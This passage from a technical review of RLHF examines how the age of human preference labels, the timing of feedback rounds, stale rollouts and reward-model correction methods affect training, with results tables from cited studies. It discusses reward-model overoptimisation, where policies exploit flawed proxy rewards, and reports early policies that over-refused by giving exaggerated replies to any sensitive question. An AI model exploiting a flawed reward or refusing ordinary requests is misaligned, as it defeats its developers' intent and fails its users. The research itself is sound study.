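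The earlier part of a conversation can go out of date along with the response, because a policy that answers differently at the first turn gets different follow-up questions. A test on stored conversations doesn't capture this change. The appendix doesn't isolate the effect of new wording in the policy's own responses, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to an outdated reward model.

### Fresh outputs with a fixed judge

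Much of the later research addresses the narrower question of whether training on a policy's latest outputs helps when no person judges them. Tang and colleagues compared their online and offline methods on four datasets of human comparisons. They relabelled each dataset with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, the counterpart of Gao and colleagues' gold reward model. The offline method trained directly on the relabelled pairs, while the online method used them only to train a smaller preference model, which judged the policy's new responses.

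Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO, so only the source of the training pairs differed. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally won more comparisons judged by the golden model, and its best result was higher on every dataset. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena, a set of comparisons between chatbots. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so better tuning can't explain the online method's advantage.

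The online method's preference model became less accurate as the policy's outputs grew less like the labelled pairs, but using it still gave better results than training the policy directly on those pairs. Old labels can therefore remain useful even when the outputs they describe are no longer good training data for the policy.

The reason lies partly in how these methods use a pair. They reward the policy for making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and makes the rejected one twenty times less probable. The difference in log-probability changes by:

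log(1/2) − log(1/20) = −0.69 + 3.00 = +2.31

The loss improves even though the policy now generates both responses less often. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in any labelled pair. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen responses became less probable during training, and that the drop was largest with the offline method. When the pairs come from the current policy, responses that gained probability appear in the next batch, and the preference model can score the bad ones lower.

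Tang and colleagues also tested the effect of the data's timing separately from that of its variety. They saved all the pairs that the online method had generated, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. This policy saw the same responses and labels as the online one, but in an order that no longer matched its own behaviour as it trained. On most of the datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline policy. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

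However, the shuffled data came close to the online result on Chat Arena, and also when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair. Imitation directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so it avoids the problem in the calculation above. Larger policies narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three datasets, though the gap between online data and the original pairs shrank more slowly. How much fresh outputs help therefore depends partly on the training algorithm and the model's size.

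Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how old the outputs can be before performance suffers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before they refreshed the model that wrote the responses. A program checked each final maths answer against the correct one, and a fixed reward model scored the chat responses. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both judged by a version of GPT-4.

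| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |

Offline training produced 56% of the improvement that online training did on Math500, and 44% on NuminaMath. A correct answer to a maths problem stays correct, so neither changing standards nor a reward model's extrapolation errors can explain the gap. The old outputs must have been less useful for training, plausibly because they contain the starting model's mistakes, and a better model needs practice with the mistakes it still makes.

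In maths, refreshing the outputs every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The chat results are less clear. With GPT-4o as the judge, the Arena-Hard score was 43.0 with a refresh every ten updates and 50.4 with a refresh at every update, but the AlpacaEval scores were almost the same. A small lag seems to do little harm, as in the shuffling test. These lags can't be converted into days or weeks of human labelling, because the judge was always available and the number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved.

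### Newer outputs or better ones

Tang and colleagues tested whether fresh feedback helps only because later policies usually write better responses. They sampled pairs of responses from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the golden model. They then used these pairs to train a policy from the original starting point, but it improved only slightly. The training pairs had excellent responses and reliable labels, but the responses were very different from anything the starting policy would write.

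The researchers then tried other combinations. Pairing a response from the starting policy with one from the online policy after 800 updates worked much better than pairing responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Taking at least one response from the policy about to be trained helped most. A big difference in quality between the two responses was not enough by itself.

In these tests, the unhelpful feedback was on a later policy than the one being trained. Feedback can therefore be too new as well as too old, so "fresh" is a misleading term for useful feedback. The pairs have to be close to the policy when it trains on them. During a single training run, the closest pairs are usually the most recent, but a developer who restarts from an earlier checkpoint may do better with older ones.

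By contrast, InCo-DPO, a 2025 study of the balance between response quality and distance from the policy, found that a stronger model's responses were better training data than the model's own for one base model, but not for instruction-tuned models. A weak model may produce so few good responses that comparing them teaches it little, so better responses could help more even if they are further from its policy. An instruction-tuned model already produces more good responses. This explanation would fit the results, but a comparison of a few models can't establish it.

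Bai and colleagues' results with smaller models are another counterexample to any simple rule about distance between policies. Nearly all their labels were for responses from 52-billion-parameter models, yet the researchers used these labels to improve policies more than fifty times smaller. Training was less stable for the small models, which Bai and colleagues attribute to those models' unfamiliar responses, but feedback on a very different policy was still much better than none. Bai and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model and then trained the small policies with it, whereas Tang and colleagues trained their policy directly on the distant responses.

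*RewardBench 2*, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, found that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. Models from the same family may share habits of wording, which would make the policy's responses more familiar to the reward model. Developers who switch to a new model family can therefore have a poorly matched reward model even if their labels are recent, and the resulting problems can look like the effects of outdated feedback.

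The apparent efficiency of fresh data also depends on what else changes with it. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) started with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 10,000 offline pairs. They then added pairs of the model's own responses and compared the result with training on 100,000 offline pairs. The chat score is the win rate on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, and the OpenLLM score is an average over tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning.

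| Training pairs | Chat score | OpenLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 offline, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.32 |
| 100,000 offline | 14.9 | 55.96 |

On the chat benchmark, 10,000 online pairs added almost as much as 90,000 more offline ones. Newer outputs can't explain all of this ninefold difference, because the two sets of pairs also differed in other ways. People had judged about two thirds of the offline pairs and versions of GPT-4 the rest, while a small ranking model called Pair-RM judged the online pairs. More than a quarter of the offline pairs were summaries of Reddit posts, which are unlikely to help much on a chat benchmark, while the online pairs all answered prompts from a general instruction dataset. For the online pairs,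 Yu and colleagues also sampled five responses to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst, which gives a clearer contrast than two responses taken at random.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a human judgement's age. A labeller that is a fixed program or model judges an output the same way at any time. The two language-model studies with fresh human labels changed the outputs and the judgements together. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask today's labellers to judge the old pairs again, then train one reward model on the original judgements and another on the new ones. Any difference between the resulting policies, beyond the usual noise, would come from the labellers. A third reward model, trained on today's judgements of current outputs of similar quality, would show how much the outputs matter.

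### Tasks with large and small effects

The two style tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* are the clearest cases where feedback on earlier policies was enough. Both asked for a 24-token continuation with one recognisable quality. Models trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as models trained on 20,000, so the reward model needed relatively few labels to recognise that quality. The researchers point out that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples because pretraining has already taught them most of what they need.

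The style policies had moved far from the labelled outputs. For sentiment, the researchers set the KL divergence at 10 nats, about as far as choosing the best of 60,000 samples would move it. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm from using old labels. If a policy moves a long way towards more cheerful text and the reward model can still identify cheerful text accurately, the old labels remain good training data.

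Labels for summaries have to capture more than labels for style, because a fluent, well-organised summary can still be wrong about who did what, and each new way of writing creates new opportunities for error. The starting model in the same study wrote accurate summaries for only 6 of 30 texts in each dataset. Few pairs of its outputs would contain two accurate summaries, so the labels would give a reward model little training in choosing between them, which it must do once the policy improves. This may be why online collection helped with summaries and not with style, although the summarisation models also had twelve times as many labels.

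The Pong result suggests that the effect is largest when the early policy never reaches the situations that matter later. Something similar can happen with language models if labellers see only good or only bad responses. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses and choose the worse of each pair. The conversations therefore moved towards bad behaviour, and the reward model's training data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests.

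Many policies trained earlier in that project learned to avoid harm in the easiest way, by giving the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they advised users who expressed slight displeasure to seek professional help. Their harmlessness scores were at the very top of the range in the labelled data, where there were few examples, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the range. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future. Newer labels collected under the old instructions would also have included few examples with such high harmlessness scores.

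Training on fresh outputs does less to improve a model's knowledge. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, online pairs raised the chat score but left the OpenLLM average unchanged. The researchers suggest that a model is unlikely to learn new facts or skills by comparing its own responses. The maths results show that a model can still become more reliable at problems it sometimes solves. But if every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, Lanchantin and colleagues' method skips the problem because there is no correct answer to prefer, no matter how recently the model wrote the answers.

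## Collecting feedback in rounds, with its delays and falling gains

Developers who want feedback on the current policy must decide how often to ask for it and what to do with the feedback they already have. In the online condition of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labels arrived almost continuously. The online policies wrote the better summaries, but the researchers recommended collecting labels less often.

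### A continuous schedule and its costs

The researchers trained each policy for 2 million episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one response. Before episode n, they required this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) [1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²]

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts and N is the final total. Halfway through training, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so three quarters of the online labels are due by then. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. Collecting most of the labels early suits a policy that changes fastest at the beginning.

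The researchers fitted the reward model before the first episode and refitted it 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each time, they started from the original language model and trained for one pass over all the labels collected so far, so the early labels stayed in use to the end. If they refitted after each 5% of the online labels, the first refit would have come after about 50,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The reward model would then have stayed fixed for more than the last fifth of the policy's training.

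Even this scheme had a delay, because the researchers kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for the labellers. If they collected 50,000 labels online, the schedule would start at one label every 20 episodes, so 1,000 queries would cover about 20,000 episodes, or roughly 40 training batches for the summarisation policies. Halfway through, the rate would be one label every 40 episodes, and the same queue would cover 40,000 episodes.

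The researchers preferred batches for three reasons. Without them, labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran at the same time, so a bug in one broke the whole process. Debugging one part at a time was also hard, and they often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Finally, quality control suffered because a poor labeller's answers could already have been used to train the reward model by the time anyone noticed.

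Developers planned to work in rounds instead. They would collect labels on the starting model's outputs, fit a reward model, train the policy with it frozen, then sample from the new policy and repeat. Each batch of labels can take much longer to come back, which leaves time to check it, but the policy trains for a whole round without correction. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that updating a large language model is expensive, which favours a few updates on very large batches.

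### Weekly batches and six-week contracts

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected feedback in weekly rounds. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, also collected it weekly. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) attributes the benefit of such rounds to exploring more of the possible responses, so fewer outputs are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

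The Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets and kept them in the training mixture throughout. If a weekly batch added 50,000 comparisons and every comparison had equal weight, the new ones would make up about 3% of the data. Developers may therefore need to give recent labels extra weight, or drop old ones as Christiano and colleagues did in their Atari experiments.

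*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes buying labels from an outside company. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the data from those batches for poor quality. The aim is for the labels to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert cites Llama 2's 14 stages of data collection as a case where this worked, but warns that it often doesn't.

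Turnaround time limits how current the labels can be. Suppose labellers work on a six-week contract, and each batch takes a week to label and another week to train on. In week three, they compare outputs from a policy trained only on week one's labels, because the developers are still training on week two's. In week six, they compare outputs from a policy trained on the first four batches. The policy trained on all six batches is ready only after the contract ends, so its outputs get no labels unless the developers buy more.

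Labels can also go stale before anyone uses them. Lambert warns that this often happens when a team's training pipeline isn't ready for the data. The team can't always postpone the work, because labelling companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding well in advance. A team whose model isn't improving may therefore have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a checkpoint it has little confidence in.

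Developers have disclosed little about their recent labelling schedules. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences. Outsiders also don't know how much the latest models rely on human labels rather than labels from other AI systems, which take far less time to collect. The weekly collection schedules of 2022 and 2023 are therefore weak evidence about current practice.

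### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to carry over from one round to the next. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which they first trained on example answers to produce a supervised checkpoint. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which one counted as preferred. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on the labels and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per design, except for the design that used only the newest labels and reward model and restarted the policy each time, which had only four seeds.

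The experiment restarted the policy from its supervised checkpoint in every round and compared three ways of using the labels. The reward model was trained on the newest 1,000 labels, on all the labels so far, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Keeping all the labels gave the highest gold scores, especially when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. All three methods did much better than a single round of feedback, which led to negative gold scores for policies that moved beyond about 200 nats.

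By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the labels had 4,000, while the one trained on only the newest had 1,000. The first model's success could come from having more labels. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test of whether age matters. It had 1,000 labels, about 250 from each round, and the model trained on it did slightly better than the one trained on 1,000 new labels. With so few seeds the difference may be noise, but replacing three quarters of the new labels with older ones evidently did little harm.

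Old labels may have been so useful because each new policy started from the supervised checkpoint and again produced the kinds of output the early labels covered. Old labels also record mistakes that the policy has stopped making. In the email summary example, suppose labellers reject padded summaries in the second round and the policy stops padding. The third round's pairs then contain no padding, so a reward model trained only on them has no evidence that labellers dislike it, and the next policy could start padding again.

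Combining old reward models worked less well than keeping old labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the reward models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did no better overall than using the newest reward model alone. By the fourth round, with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest nearly matched keeping all the labels.

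The safest starting point for the policy in each round was the supervised checkpoint, although restarting there discards the previous round's progress and may limit how good the policy can become. When the researchers continued training the latest policy, using an equal sample of labels from every round, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies trained with the same sampling method but restarted each round kept improving.

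Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's choices had become less varied. Fresh labels can correct a reward model, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the policy still produces. As a compromise, they started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs couldn't recover.

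For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The results may not carry over to a large project with human labellers. The gold model's preferences never changed, so old labels stayed as correct as when they were made, and the experiment can't show whether developers should discount labels by age. The policies also moved much further than the 6 to 10 nats of the style tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 labels to do much better than chance, more than the 1,000 used here, so discarding old labels may have been unusually harmful in this experiment.

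### Why later rounds gain less

Gains would fall somewhat from round to round even if the age of the labels made no difference. Under Aouad and colleagues' ceiling, with p at 1 and no limit from the KL budget, 1,000 comparisons allow an average gain of at most 3.90σ. Each further 1,000 raises the ceiling by less, to 4.07σ, then 4.17σ, then 4.24σ. Their theory assumes a fixed policy, but it shows that falling gains alone don't prove that newer outputs have stopped being useful.

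Rounds also gain less as the reward model runs out of errors to correct. Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of predictive models that change the data they later have to predict. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can train a policy against it, collect labels on that policy's outputs, refit the reward model and get the same parameters back:

φ = the parameters that minimise the average loss on outputs from the policy trained against φ

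At that point, another round of labels would change nothing. The earlier summary-length example shows how rounds can approach this point. True quality is 4y − y², where y is length in units of twenty words, and the reward model can only be a straight line. Suppose that in each round, developers fit the line only to summaries around the current average length, then train the policy until that average has changed by five words for each point of slope. The summaries always vary by ten words either side of the average.

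| Policy | Average length, in words | Slope of the line fitted to its summaries | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| After round 1 | 25 | 1.50 | 3.35 |
| After round 2 | 32.5 | 0.75 | 3.78 |
| After round 3 | 36.3 | 0.38 | 3.88 |
| After round 4 | 38.1 | 0.19 | 3.91 |

The first round adds 1.69 points and the fourth adds 0.03. The policy approaches forty words, where the fitted line is flat.

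The policy's average length never settles if the developers train the policy too far in each round. Suppose the average length changes by twenty words for each point of slope. It then goes from 10 words to 70 in the first round, back to 10 in the second, and so on forever, even though every label is correct and every reward model is new. So the number of rounds matters less than how far the policy moves between them.

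Pooling the labels doesn't help in this example, because a single line fitted equally to summaries of around 10 and 70 words is flat, so a policy at 70 words would stay there. A reward model that could represent the true curve would benefit from both sets of labels, because together they show that quality rises and then falls. Keeping old labels is safest when the reward model is flexible enough to fit both old and new outputs.

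The known guarantees that rounds will converge apply only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. Developers therefore can't assume that running more rounds will make the process converge.

### Which outputs to send for labelling

People can judge only a tiny fraction of what a policy writes, so which outputs they judge matters as well as when. One approach, called active selection, is to ask people about the pairs of outputs on which the reward model is least certain. But the questions that would most improve the reward model overall may not be the ones that most help the policy in training, a problem researchers call query-policy misalignment. For example, a reward model might be uncertain about summaries written in verse, but asking about them would be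 of little use to a policy that never writes verse.

Sampling from a recent policy avoids much of this waste, but it shows labellers only what the policy writes now, and the next stage of training may produce different responses. Bai and colleagues' rejection sampling partly previews these by picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, which shifts the output distribution by about 1.8 nats towards responses the reward model scores highly. Labellers can then reject some of the overrated responses before training makes them common.

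Queries can also compare outputs from different checkpoints. If every pair comes from a single policy, no label directly compares new outputs with old ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, some queries contained two outputs from the original model and two from the current policy. The answers showed how often people preferred the current policy's outputs, and could also serve as training data for the reward model.

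As a policy narrows, its responses become more alike and harder to rank. The same researchers warned that people often disagree about pairs of similar outputs, even when they understand the task in the same way. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries.

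Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better of two responses 88% of the time if their scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. When the scores differ by 2, a majority of three independent labellers is right about 96% of the time. When they differ by 0.2, developers would need roughly 270 independent labellers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Developers can get more varied pairs by drawing on more than one policy. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* takes the two responses in each pair from two policies and studies how to balance exploring new responses against using those already known to be good. However, responses unlike the current policy's may be less useful for training it.

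### Stale rollouts are a separate problem

Much recent research on "staleness" concerns the age of the policy's own responses, called rollouts, and involves no human labels. In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of responses, then stops generating while it is trained on them. Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time on separate processors. This saves time, but the policy has already changed by the time it is trained on a response.

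Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured how much training on old rollouts harms a policy when the reward model stays fixed. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and scored the results with a gold reward model. They varied the number of batches, from 1 to 64, that a policy generated before training on any of them. With 64 batches, the policy had already been updated 63 times when it began training on the last one, and it generated new responses only four times in the whole run.

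With PPO, using more batches lowered the win rate, though two batches did almost as well as one. All the runs fell on roughly the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting policy. Old rollouts slowed the policy's progress along this curve without changing the curve's shape. By contrast, Gao and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes and found that errors in a reward model change the shape of such curves.

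Model size also affects the two problems differently. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, larger policies were more robust to old rollouts. Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't make training more robust to old rollouts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy made little difference to overoptimisation, so it may help with old rollouts but do little about a reward model trained on outdated labels.

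Online DPO was the most robust to old rollouts and the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 batches. It has the reward model rank two new responses, then trains on the pair. Imitating the better of two responses was less robust, so online DPO's advantage probably comes from contrasting good responses with bad ones.

A short delay did no measurable harm to a larger model. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on responses from one step earlier. GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as for a synchronously trained version, and training took 38% less time. When they trained on the best and worst of four summaries instead of a single pair, they reached the same win rate in half as many steps, but the policy moved further from its starting point.

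Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined longer delays in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. GRPO, a common algorithm for training models to reason, has the policy write several answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group's average. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on maths problems and checked the answers with a program. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, which send the latest parameters to the copy of the model that writes the answers.

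The table shows how many updates passed before a run collapsed, meaning that its reward suddenly fell. Both models gave the same results.

| Updates between synchronisations | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | No collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the number of updates between synchronisations multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 16 × 10⁻⁷ and collapsed when it was 32 × 10⁻⁷ or more. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. The product matters because the current policy differs from the one that generated the answers by the sum of all the updates in between, and the learning rate scales each update.

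Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. A developer who lowers the learning rate may therefore only delay the collapse, and a run may still be unstable after a long period of rising reward. At the longest interval, the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable for about 1,400 updates with learning rates of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ or below.

The researchers could record a collapse only at a synchronisation, so the exact agreement across the table is weaker evidence than it looks. With an interval of 32, the earliest possible reading was 32. The researchers also ran most settings only once, although three seeds of the 3-billion-parameter model gave identical readings at an interval of 32. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters followed the same pattern at an interval of 16, but lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to collapse.

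Long delays are manageable with other algorithms. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that old rollouts produce very uneven importance ratios, so a few responses dominate each update. If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the usual formula for effective sample size gives:

(99 × 0.5 + 50)² / (99 × 0.5² + 50²) ≈ 3.9

The hundred responses carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and report stable training on rollouts 128 steps old. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) report no loss of performance with their own method on rollouts at least 256 updates old.

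These methods correct for the age of the responses but leave the reward unchanged, so they can't make up for a reward model trained on outdated human labels.

Song and colleagues' results are still relevant to human labels. A delay of 32 updates was harmless at one learning rate and very harmful at another, and turnaround time in weeks probably predicts the harm just as poorly. Labels may still describe the policy well after a month if it has hardly changed, but may be out of date after one night of heavy training.

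## Correcting the reward model without new human labels

A policy can change faster than people can label its outputs, and new labels are expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to correct reward models using existing human labels, sometimes adding unlabelled outputs from the current policy or labels from another model.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues, who traced reward-model drift to covariate shift, propose to correct it by making some old labels count more than others. In their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, the weight of a label depends on how likely the current policy πᵢ is to write the two judged responses, compared with the policy π₁ that wrote them:

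w = [πᵢ(chosen | x) / π₁(chosen | x)] × [πᵢ(rejected | x) / π₁(rejected | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Developers multiply the label's loss by this weight and refit the reward model. With enough labels, this gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's outputs, even though nobody has judged any of them. Like Deep COACH's importance ratio, the weight doesn't change the verdict, so the method assumes that people would still judge the responses the same way.

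In the summary-length example, a straight-line reward model slopes the wrong way for long summaries, even if one in a hundred of the old summaries was sixty to eighty words long. If the current policy writes only summaries of that length, reweighting removes the short ones from the loss, and the line slopes downwards as it should. But each label compares two summaries, and both must be long for the label to count, which is true of only about one pair in 10,000. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would therefore contain about ten useful labels. Reweighting cannot help if the old policy never wrote a long summary.

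Less extreme weights also cause problems, because a few labels can dominate the rest, as happens with old rollouts. If 10 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is only about 39. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight rose from 1 to 50, the same guarantee would therefore require 2,500 times as many labels.

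In principle, developers should recompute the weights after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues did it once every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they retrained the reward model, reset PPO's estimate of future reward, and began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. Two retrainings lengthened a run from 549 minutes to 653. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The same gold model had supplied the training labels.

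| Policy and task | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds and the others come from single runs. The gains are large for summaries and small for chat, but reweighting may not have caused them. To keep the effective sample size up, the researchers used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10, then raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest weight was about 1.002. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still kept about 90% of its weight, so the retrained reward model probably differed little from the original.

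An ablation supports the same conclusion. With one seed on the summary task, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Weakening the KL penalty in standard training also helped, but less. The best evidence for reweighting itself is the paper's toy task, where the researchers used the raw weights and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

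Developers also need to know how likely the old policy was to generate each judged response. This is easy to calculate if one saved checkpoint generated them all, but harder if the dataset mixes responses from several policies with human-written answers.

### Learning from unlabelled outputs

Developers can generate as many unlabelled responses from the current policy as they want. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such responses to make the reward model represent new outputs similarly to old ones. Its method, DIAL, uses a language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. One small network, the reward head, learns from the labelled pairs to turn an embedding into a score. Another, the critic, learns to tell labelled from unlabelled text by its embedding, while the language model learns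 to produce embeddings that the critic can't tell apart.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of embeddings, which is the least average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on the reward model's error:

error on new text ≤ error on labelled text + K × W / 2

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and K limits how quickly the score can change as the text changes. Training jointly reduces the error on labelled text and the Wasserstein distance, neither of which requires labels on the new text.

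DIAL did well when the wording changed but the standard of quality did not. With labels on English answers from Reddit, it raised average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations from 62.1% to 66.1%, and was often about as accurate as a model trained on labels in the target language. On a harder test, the labels were for short fragments of arguments and the new texts were full student essays. DIAL raised the correlation with the essays' true scores from 0.508 to 0.556, which closed about 14% of the gap to the 0.855 reached by a model trained on labelled essays.

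None of Wu and Choudhury's tests involved a policy that drifted during training. A summariser whose outputs grow longer is more like the essay test than the translation test, and matching the embeddings could do harm. Suppose DIAL matches summaries of sixty to eighty words with those of up to twenty words, pairing the longest with the longest. The reward head has learned from the short summaries that longer is better, so it would prefer the longer of any two long summaries even though the shorter is better. The critic would not detect the error, because it only measures how similar the two sets are.

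Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, train a policy in the usual way, use its outputs to retrain the reward model, and then train a new policy from the supervised checkpoint. They tried two ways of retraining. The first treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same thing, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share. The second creates artificial preference labels. The policy answers an instruction ten times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, they label an answer from it as better than one from another group.

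On AlpacaFarm, a chat benchmark with 805 instructions, people preferred the PPO policy's answers to a reference model's 55.1% of the time. This rose to 56.5% with shared representations and 57.4% with artificial labels. Each figure has a sampling error of almost two percentage points, so the human judgments alone are weak evidence that either method helps, but automatic judges ranked the methods in the same order on three benchmarks. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the artificial-label method and found that it did worse than standard training in three of four comparisons. However, they used it as a baseline for their own competing method, and on summaries it trained on fewer samples than PPO did.

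The most common answer isn't always the best one. If seven of ten summaries say the meeting is still on Monday and three correctly say Thursday, the artificial label favours the Monday summaries. Training tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so its mistakes may also become more consistent. The method would then treat that consistency as evidence that the mistaken answers are right.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from a sign of drift that requires no labels. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and found that the differences between the reward model's scores became less varied as the policy trained. MetaRM, which first appeared in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), tries to restore the differences. At each step, it:

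1. measures how far apart the reward model scores several responses that the current policy wrote to the same prompt;
2. makes a temporary copy of the parameters, changed in the direction that widens those gaps;
3. computes the ordinary loss of that copy on old labelled pairs, and the gradient of that loss;
4. applies the gradient to the original parameters.

This makes the reward model learn more from old pairs that also help it separate new responses, and less from the rest. Dou and colleagues ran several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using the same human labels throughout. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the trained policy to the supervised checkpoint. Ties account for up to 39% of the comparisons.

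| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
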